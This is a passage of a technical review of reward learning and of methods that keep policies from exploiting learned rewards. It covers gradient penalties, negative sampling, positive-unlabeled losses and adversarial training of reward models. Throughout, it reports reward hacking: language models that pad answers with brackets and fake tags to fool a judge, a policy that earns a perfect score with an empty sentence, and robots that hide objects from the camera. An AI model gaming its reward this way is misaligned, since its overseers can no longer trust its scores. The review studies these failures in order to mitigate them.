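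Policies performed excellently on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant without any regularizer. Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty necessary on the same four robots. Orsini and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study using only one set of training settings. One important setting is the discriminator's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates. Without a regularizer, the best rate was 0.000001, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A discriminator that learns slowly probably overfits less before the policy's behavior changes.

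In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, if less directly. For example, weight decay keeps the weights small, which limits how sharply the output can change. The reply is plausible, but it makes the original claim harder to test, because almost anything that prevents overfitting could count as a smoothness constraint. A direct test would measure the input gradients of the discriminators that succeeded without a regularizer. If those gradients were steep, smoothness would not be necessary.

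Orsini and colleagues also found that in some environments, the choice of regularizer interacted strongly with how they rescaled the observations. A Lipschitz constraint should be sensitive to rescaling, because rescaling the inputs changes the distances between them.

Most of these demonstrations came from trained policies, but two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, also had human demonstrations. Regularization helped more with the human data, which suggests that a discriminator overfits more easily to people's habits. On these two tasks, the smoothness methods did worse than the positive-unlabeled loss that Xu and Denil proposed, which doesn't treat everything the policy does as failure. Blondé and colleagues had found that this loss failed to produce expert-like behavior on any of their tasks. The learning rate may also explain this difference, since the loss worked much better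 in the larger study when the discriminator had a low learning rate.

### What this implies for frozen rewards

Both imitation studies judge the reward by the policy trained alongside it. If that policy finds a region that the discriminator overrates, the discriminator's next update labels the behavior as the policy's and lowers its score. A frozen reward is no longer corrected this way. The studies therefore give direct evidence that regularization stabilizes joint training, but only indirect evidence about whether a new policy could learn from the frozen reward. A new policy trained on a smooth reward could still fail, as policies trained on adversarial rewards did in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments.

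Blondé and colleagues included one frozen reward. Before any policy training, they trained a network on expert data to predict the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The reward was high wherever the prediction error was small, on the theory that such states resemble the expert's. Policies trained on it stopped improving early on every task. They learned to stay upright until time ran out, and nearly all states then earned about the same reward, so imitating the expert more closely would barely have raised it. The result shows that a frozen reward can fail by being too flat, but not whether smoothness would have helped, because the researchers did not apply the gradient penalty to this reward.

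A direct experiment would be to freeze discriminators trained with and without the gradient penalty, then train new policies on each. Varying where the penalty is applied would also show whether it has to cover the states where a new policy starts.

### Penalizing the policy's gradient

For language models, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward network unchanged and add a penalty to policy training. Let J(θ) be the average learned reward of a policy with weights θ. They maximize

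J(θ) − λ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where ∇J(θ) is the gradient of the average learned reward with respect to the policy's weights. The usual alternative is the KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular choice as of 2026, noting that many other techniques have appeared in the literature and then disappeared.

To see what the new penalty does, suppose the policy has a single weight and J has two peaks. J is 1.25 − 5x² near the sharp peak and 1 − 0.5x² near the broad one, where x is the distance from the top of that peak. Training is noisy, so assume the weight stays about 0.1 from the top of whichever peak it reaches.

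| Peak | Average learned reward | Gradient | Objective with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.20 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Broad | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The penalty makes the broad peak better than the sharp one, reversing their original order. The gradient is zero at the top of both peaks, so the penalty disappears there, and the method relies on the policy not being exactly at the top.

Adding the penalty increases training time only slightly. After computing the policy's gradient, the program takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients to estimate how to shrink the gradient. On math problems, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

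### From flat peaks to accurate rewards

The argument for the method is that high scores on flat peaks are more trustworthy. Penalizing the policy's gradient favors peaks where small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the average reward. Such changes also alter the policy's actions slightly, so similar actions should rarely get very different scores at these peaks. If the true reward is Lipschitz with constant L, two actions at most d apart differ in true reward by at most Ld. If their learned rewards differ by more than Ld, the learned reward must be wrong about that pair.

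Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost of such errors. If p is the probability that the policy produces such a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss on its behavior exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 × (logistic(K) − logistic(Ld))² × p.

With K = 2, Ld = 0.1 and p = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025.

The bound shows that a sharp learned reward is inaccurate, but not that a flat one is accurate. If p is zero, the bound guarantees only that the excess loss is at least zero, which is always true. A network could wrongly score every broken plate exactly 1 above every intact plate and still be perfectly flat among the broken ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could favor flat regions where the reward is wrong, and that a small gradient would then be misleading, but they say they know of no rewards with this property.

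The argument also assumes continuous actions, a policy that adds a fixed amount of normally distributed noise to them, and a learned reward whose slope changes gradually. Language models, however, choose discrete tokens and can become almost deterministic. The true reward also has to be smooth under some distance between responses, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning. They concede that smoothness is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make a correct answer worthless.

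Their measurements support the connection between gradients and accuracy. While training a small summarization model, they repeatedly reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. After each reset, the policy's gradient rose sharply and later fell, and the reward network's error on the policy's own responses fell with it. When they trained a different model with a strong explicit gradient penalty, this error dropped below its level at the start of training.

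### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on instructions and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A frozen reward network supplied the reward for instructions. For math, either a small language model judged each solution or a program checked the answer, with extra reward for formatting in both cases. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's response to a reference response for instructions, and the percentage of correct answers on test problems for math.

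| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math with judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math with judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Math with program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
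| Math with program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty gave the best result in every row. The results with a judge are the most informative, because policies exploited the judge during training but the final measurement didn't depend on it. Without a penalty, the policies learned to raise the judge's score by writing extra brackets and made-up formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The policy's gradient grew as this exploitation began.

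The gains on instructions are smaller and less certain. GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments, so those judgments don't reveal errors that the reward network learned from it. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times at 1.5B, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The math comparison may also favor the gradient penalty. The researchers tried two learning rates for it and used the better one, but they report no such search for the KL penalty, whose strength they carried over from the instruction experiments.

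The gradient penalty did less well on summarization. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters reached 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty, and 78.1% with a tuned KL penalty and regular resets of the reference point. In separate tests of design details, the explicit gradient penalty reached at most 58.4% on the same task. Those tests used one run per setting and may not be comparable with the main results, but they give some reason to doubt that the gradient penalty is always better.

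The success of the resets is hard to attribute to flatness. In theory, training to completion five times with a reset after each round gives the same policy as training once with a KL penalty one fifth as strong. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried weaker penalties and a penalty that weakened on the same schedule as the resets. The scheduled penalty helped, but less than the resets did. They suggest that resetting also keeps the policy near the good region it has already found, which would be a benefit separate from a small gradient.

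### Are the wrong peaks sharp or wide?

Tiwari and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the shape of reward errors, describing the peaks as wide and easy to exploit. They found 100 tokens that raised the smallest Skywork process reward model's score on flawed solutions, then changed the tokens in small steps and plotted the score. The volume under the resulting surface was 2.2 times as large as around random tokens (1.495 versus 0.689).

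A large volume is weak evidence of a wide peak, however, because volume also depends on height. A peak twice as high and equally wide has twice the volume. With one token, the search reached a score of 0.289 and a volume of 1.057. With 100 tokens, the score was 3.3 times as high, but the volume was only 1.4 times as large. The higher peak therefore seems to fall off more steeply, although the two surfaces may not be strictly comparable. For the Qwen process reward model, the volume around the optimized tokens was 3.7 times that around random ones, even though the search had failed to raise the score above its starting level.

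Tiwari and colleagues change the reward model's input, while Ackermann and colleagues consider changes to the policy's weights. By the chain rule, the policy's gradient depends both on how steeply the reward changes and on how much the weights affect the policy's behavior. A policy can therefore have a small gradient where the reward is steep if its behavior hardly responds to its weights.

The volume measurements therefore don't contradict the success of the gradient penalty. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on the Qwen process reward model is a stronger challenge. It answered every problem with the same empty sentence and got a perfect score. Its training method compares several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. If all the responses are identical, none scores above average and the policy's gradient is zero. A slight change to the weights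 would probably leave the same sentence the most likely response, so the peak is flat as well. The proof by Ackermann and colleagues excludes this case by assuming a fixed amount of noise in the policy's actions.

This looks like the flat but wrong peak that Ackermann and colleagues had not encountered. Once a policy reached the peak, their penalty would be zero and would not push the policy away. The penalty might still have kept the policy from reaching it, because the score rose to its maximum within 100 steps and the gradient was probably large along the way. Training on the same process reward model with the penalty would show whether it does.

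## Can a reward network be trained to score unfamiliar states low?

In negative sampling, engineers add states to the training set and train the reward network to score them low. Unlike a gradient penalty, this determines whether the score rises or falls away from the data. In the plate example, adding a broken plate with a target of −2 corrects its random score of 0.9, which had ranked it above the rack.

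It is hard to choose which states to train the network to score low. Marking every outcome missing from the training comparisons as bad also lowers the score of a plate back in the cupboard, which its owner may like just as well as a plate in the rack. If an engineer adds only broken plates as negative examples, a plate in the trash could still score high. After each correction, the optimizer exploits whichever error is now the largest. Existing methods take their negative examples from random noise, recordings of unknown quality, a learned model of the environment, or a search for the network's mistakes.

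### Noise around the demonstrations

Azad and colleagues learn a reward from expert demonstrations alone, so they have no bad behavior to train on. They make some by adding random noise to the demonstrated states and actions. If R(s, a) is the network's score for a demonstrated state and action, the noisy copy gets the target

target = R(s, a) × exp(−d / σ²),

where d is the distance between the copy and the original, measured on the network's features of the state and on the action, and σ controls how fast the target falls. The loss is the squared difference between the copy's score and this target. Azad and colleagues call the factor Gaussian, but a Gaussian would square the distance. With σ = 0.3 and d = 0.1, their formula cuts the target to 33% of the original score, while exp(−d²/σ²) would cut it only to 89%.

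The same formula can lower the target score a lot or a little, depending on the task and settings. In Relocate, a simulated robot hand moves a ball, and each action consists of 30 numbers. With the published settings (noise of 0.1 per number, σ = 0.3), the noise in the action alone gives a distance of about 0.55, so the target is about 0.2% of the original score. In HalfCheetah, which has six numbers per action, noise of 1 and σ = 3, the target is about three quarters of the original score.

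The Relocate reward had scored noisy expert trajectories too high. After negative samples were added to training, the predicted return for these trajectories dropped at a noise level of 0.1 and fell steeply as the noise grew. The drop at 0.1 is weak evidence that the network scores unfamiliar states low, because the training negatives had the same noise level. The further fall is stronger evidence, because the noisier trajectories lie beyond most of the negatives.

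Noise of a fixed size covers only a narrow range of distances from the demonstrations. In Relocate, about 95% of the noisy actions lie between 0.4 and 0.7 from the original. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent overestimates far from the expert's behavior, and they recommend it mainly for offline training. When they froze a reward and trained a new policy on it in HalfCheetah, the policy did notably worse than one trained on the true reward. Negative samples helped only somewhat. Azad and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to distant states, but the mild target for nearby states may have contributed.

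Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. In StackCube, where a robot arm puts one cube on another, high noise levels tended to lower the policy's return. Azad and colleagues advise matching the noise to the natural variation in the demonstrations.

In three offline manipulation tasks, negative samples left the policy's performance unchanged or improved it, with larger gains on the harder tasks. The full method scored 71 on StackCube and 52 on turning a faucet, compared with 51 and 20 for behavioral cloning. However, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest true return from each run, so a policy that later learned to exploit its reward would still have counted as a success.

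### Behavior that may be good or bad

A policy's own attempts are more realistic negative examples than random noise, but some of them may be successes. Xu and Denil therefore treat these attempts as an unlabeled mixture of good and bad states.

Let D(s) be a network's estimate of the probability that state s is good. The loss for a good state is −log D(s), and the loss for a bad state is −log(1 − D(s)). No one has a set of known bad states, but their average loss can be worked out. Suppose a share η of the unlabeled states is good, and the demonstrations are typical of those good states. If every average below is of −log(1 − D), then

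average over unlabeled = η × average over good + (1 − η) × average over bad.

Moving the good states to the other side gives

(1 − η) × average over bad = average over unlabeled − η × average over demonstrations.

The complete training loss adds the ordinary term for good states, η times the average of −log D over the demonstrations.

For example, suppose half of the unlabeled states are good, and D is 0.9 on good states and 0.1 on bad ones. Then −log(1 − D) is 2.30 for good states and 0.105 for bad ones, so it averages 1.20 over the unlabeled states. Subtracting the good states' contribution, half of 2.30, leaves 0.053, which is the bad states' contribution, half of 0.105.

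A large network can make this estimate wrong by memorizing the demonstrations. If D is 0.999 on them and 0.01 on every unlabeled state, the estimate for the bad states is 0.01 − 0.5 × 6.91 = −3.44, although a loss of this kind can't be negative. The network could keep lowering its loss just by becoming more certain about the demonstrations. The non-negative correction prevents this by taking a training step that raises the estimate whenever it falls below zero, or below a small negative tolerance.

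### A network that switches off unreliable scores

Xu and Denil also use this loss to protect a reward network R trained on labeled states. A second network D learns to recognize states where R is reliable. The labeled states serve as its positive examples and the policy's experience as its unlabeled ones. The policy then receives

R(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Training a reward network to give unfamiliar states a default reward of 0 works only if rewards are never negative. Otherwise, 0 can be the highest reward, as it was in one of Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments.

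In three simulated tasks, the reward networks saw only camera images and were trained on recordings from every stage of an earlier policy's training, labeled with true rewards. Without the switch, policies found several delusions. The walking robot struck a walking pose and stood still. An arm meant to lift an object dropped it and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and an arm meant to stack cubes hid them from the camera. Taking the lowest score from several reward networks helped the walker at first, but its policy soon deteriorated because none of the networks was reliable.

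With the switch and the non-negative correction, policies performed as well as those trained on the true reward in lifting and performed optimally in stacking. A version that treated all the policy's experience as unreliable improved at first and then declined, because D had learned to recognize the particular labeled recordings. Its errors were mostly underestimates, while those of the unprotected reward network were mostly overestimates.

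Xu and Denil chose the share η by trial, and 0.5 worked best in the lifting task. When they used the same loss for imitation, the network classified nearly everything as a failure if η was low and nearly everything as a success if it was high. They also kept η fixed during training, although they note that it should rise as the policy improves. Without access to the true reward, η would be hard to tune.

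The loss also assumes that good behavior looks like the labeled or demonstrated behavior. A policy that finds a better way to do the task may get a reward of 0 for it, even if the reward network extrapolates usefully to that behavior. A policy can also still exploit a state that both networks overrate. During training, each visit to such a state adds to D's unlabeled data, which can correct D's error. A new policy trained on the two frozen networks would lack that correction.

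### The offline version

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) apply the same loss to a fixed log in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. Their method, ORIL, learns a reward from a few demonstrations and many unlabeled recordings, scores all the recordings with it, and trains a policy offline on the scored recordings. For each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, they had 8,000 recordings and used between 161 and 298 successful ones as demonstrations.

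The table gives average returns for two of the tasks.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Copy only the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, unlabeled treated as bad | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, unlabeled treated as a mixture | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows what happens if the reward network memorizes its training data and so gives every unlabeled success a reward of 0. To make memorization less harmful, Żołna and colleagues trained the reward network on only half of the unlabeled recordings. They also randomly altered the images. An alternative that keeps the network from telling the two sets apart by their opening frames did slightly better than the mixture loss on Slide (224) but much worse on Stack banana (178).

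Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the recordings were successful, so ORIL evidently tolerates a rough guess. It also worked fairly well with more bad data. When they doubled the dataset for a walking robot by adding poor recordings, ORIL's return rose from 829 to 836, while the return from copying every recording fell from 396 to 248. On a running humanoid, however, ORIL's return fell by 27%.

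These results provide little evidence about states outside the log, because ORIL's reward network scores only recorded states and its policy learns by copying recorded actions that look better than its own. ORIL can therefore solve the problem of mislabeled successes without scoring states far from the recorded ones correctly.

### States from a learned model

A learned model of the environment can supply states that are in neither the demonstrations nor the log. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, run the current policy inside such a model and lower the reward of whatever it does there. With the weights they use in practice, the loss is

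loss = (average R on model-generated behavior) − (average R on expert data) − (average of β × R over all recorded data) + a penalty on R².

This loss resembles the maximum-entropy loss for demonstrations, with the policy's simulated behavior as the background samples. It adds a weight β, which depends on how certain the environment model is about each recorded state and action. Several networks each predict the next state and a spread around it, and the largest spread is the measure of uncertainty.

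Suppose the log contains 1,000 expert examples and 1,000 others, and the model has low uncertainty on 800 of the expert examples and 700 of the others. The remaining 200 expert examples get a negative β that exactly cancels their upward push. The method spreads the lost push evenly over the 1,500 low-uncertainty examples. If an expert example normally has an upward push of 1, each of those 1,500 examples gains 200/1,500, or about 0.13.

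| Example | Upward push |
|---|---|
| Expert, model certain | 1.13 |
| Other, model certain | 0.13 |
| Expert, model uncertain | 0 |
| Other, model uncertain | 0 |

A demonstrated action can lose reward simply because there is little data near it. Lowering the reward there keeps the policy where the model is reliable, but it discards part of what the expert showed.

Yue and colleagues tested the method with just 10,000 recorded steps per dataset. The mixed datasets were half expert behavior and half medium or random behavior. For comparison, they trained policies with an offline algorithm that estimates action values conservatively but has no conservative reward.

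| Robot and data | CLARE | Behavioral cloning | Cautious values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, expert | 4,991 | 1,666 | 23 |
| Walker2d, expert and medium | 3,613 | 1,674 | 20 |
| Walker2d, expert and random | 2,874 | 18 | −525 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 4,975 | 242 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert and medium | 4,889 | 2,375 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert and random | 1,114 | −87 | −11 |

The expert's return was 5,010 on Walker2d and 10,749 on HalfCheetah, so CLARE matched it on one robot and reached less than half of it on the other. An engineer also has to choose the threshold that separates certain from uncertain examples. Stricter thresholds worked better in the published test, but the best value varied between tasks.

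Yue and colleagues also used a learned reward to train a policy in the real environment. The policy learned well and more steadily than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward's penalty on risky behavior. Azad and colleagues' reward did less well in a similar test. A simulated policy can reach states much further from the training data than random noise can, so its negatives may cover more of what a new policy encounters. But the two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether that explains the results.

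Training still lowers scores only for states that the simulated policy visits, so it doesn't lower them for real states that the model never predicts. Once the policy resembles the recorded behavior, it also stops visiting the bad states it reached early in training, and later updates may raise those states' scores again.

### Inputs found by gradient ascent

One method searches directly for the network's errors. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies it to engineering design, where a network learns from past experiments to predict how good a design is. The network does not learn from human judgments, but the problem is the same because an optimizer then looks for the design with the highest prediction.

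During training, they start from recorded designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network f. The designs they reach become negative examples in the loss

loss = ½ × average of (f(x) − y)² over the data + α × (average f over found designs − average f over the data),

where y is the measured quality and α sets the degree of caution.

In a lookup table, this loss sets each recorded design's score to its measured value plus α, as long as no search ends at that design. A design found only by search has no target value, so every update lowers its score by the same amount until searches stop reaching it. Searches then end at the design with the next-highest erroneous score, training lowers that score too, and the process repeats.

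Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the network doesn't overestimate, on average, the designs the search finds. The guarantee covers only designs reachable within the 50 ascent steps used in training, so their final search also takes 50 steps. The network may still overestimate a single design, and the guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of search, such as a policy learning by trial and error. If α is too large, every step away from the data lowers the score, so the optimizer can't move away from the data.

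The next table shows the median true quality of 128 proposed designs on five tasks. Higher is better.

| Task | Best design in the data | Ordinary network | Average of several networks | Conservative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the robot Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| Body of the robot D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Controller for Hopper | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.375 |
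| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| DNA sequence | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.497 |

On the three robot tasks, gradient ascent on an ordinary network led to very poor designs, and the conservative network prevented much of the damage. On the DNA and superconductor tasks, the ordinary network extrapolated correctly, and its typical proposal was better than everything in the data. The conservative network lost part of that gain on the DNA task and all of it on the superconductor task.

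The conservative network looks better if only the best of the 128 designs counts. By that measure, its normalized average over seven tasks was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the average of several networks and 0.750 for a single ordinary network. The measure is useful for an engineer who can test all 128 designs, but it leaves out the failures among the other 127.

Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically so that the designs their search finds score, on average, at most τ above the data. They report that a larger τ made the search more stable, which is puzzling because a larger τ permits more overestimation.

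### Adversarial responses as rejected examples

For language models, Bukharin and colleagues train an attacker to find responses that a reward model overrates, then add them to the training data as rejected responses. The attacker needs a sign that a high-scoring response is bad. It gets this from a second reward model, and maximizes

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ exceeds the average score of ordinary responses,

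where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the second one, and λ is between 8 and 12. An ordinary response with an above-average score serves as the preferred response in each new comparison, so no person has to label anything.

Automatically labeling the attacker's responses as worse is reasonable only if they are worse. In a test where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, disagreement between the two smaller models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation with the quality of the attacker's responses (−0.70). On three leading public reward models, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, so some of the automatic labels would be doubtful there.

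Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such comparisons, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train two to three times as long before their quality declined, although their best quality improved only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary benchmark would barely have shown the change. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

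The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that this attacker found no more weaknesses. If both reward models overrate a response, the attacker is not trained to produce it. In the synthetic test, the two models came from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that such models share many errors. Among the public models, one gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to responses with nonsense in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one rarely worked on the others. An attacker that starts from fluent text may also never produce the scrambled text that Zhang and colleagues used.

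Adding more than about 1,000 negatives of the same kind made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to each other.

### Wrong steps in mathematics

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a process reward model together with a generator that attacks it. The generator is trained to turn a correct step from a mathematical solution into a wrong step that the reward model accepts. It receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the reward model detects the error and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for each correct judgment and −1 for each mistake.

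The penalty of −1 discourages negatives that are in fact good, but it requires a program to check whether a step is wrong. The program compares the step with a reference solution on text similarity, names and numbers, and the order of operations. It could mark a correct step as wrong if the step uses a different method from the reference. The training data include wrong steps from both the current and earlier versions of the generator, to keep old errors from returning, and half of the data are correct steps.

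Juneja and colleagues also used the resulting reward model to train the language model Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on the MATH500 test from 76.8% to 86.8%. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 80.0%, and the strongest earlier process reward model gave 83.0%. On JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 58.6%, compared with 48.2% and 51.6% for the other two rewards. These results are better than those Tiwari and colleagues got from their process reward models, but final accuracies don't show whether the policy would have learned to exploit the reward model with longer training.

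The reward model still misses errors that the generator seldom makes. It accepted a solution that applied a theorem about alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator is too small to produce such mistakes. Consistent with this, enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters improved results more than enlarging the reward model by the same amount.

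Juneja and colleagues also present a proof that training converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone. The proof relies on penalties that give each side a single best reply, but that doesn't guarantee convergence in general. Suppose one player picks x and earns 2xy − x²/2, while the other picks y and earns 2xy − y²/2. Each player's single best reply is twice the other's choice, so if they start from a nonzero choice and take turns replying, the choices double without end. Juneja and colleagues add that they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

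### Results from 2026

Later work on language models supports adversarial training but doesn't settle the question of coverage. Tamber and colleagues trained policies on reward models that had been adversarially trained in several ways. These policies stayed closer to their starting model than policies trained on ordinary reward models, and a language-model judge tended to prefer them. Stronger adversarial training kept the policies closer still, without significantly changing their judged quality. They may have stayed closer because they exploited fewer errors in the reward model, or because the reward model gave less reward for any change, good or bad.

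*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses a second network to switch off unreliable scores. A language model, the Hacker, learns to find exploits, and a classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal features. Policy training then suppresses the reward of any response the Auditor flags. The Auditor learns from a deliberate search for exploits rather than from wherever the policy happened to go, as Xu and Denil's network did. It can still miss exploits unlike those the Hacker found.

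*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model's weights without retraining it. It identifies directions in the model's features that correspond to known kinds of exploit, such as a polished style without better content, and removes those directions from the weights that turn features into a score. If the weights are (3, 4) and the exploit lies along the second feature, the new weights are (3, 0). The second feature then has no effect on the score of any response, including responses unlike the examples that revealed the exploit. But the edit also removes any useful information that feature contributed to the score, and exploits in unidentified directions can still affect the score.
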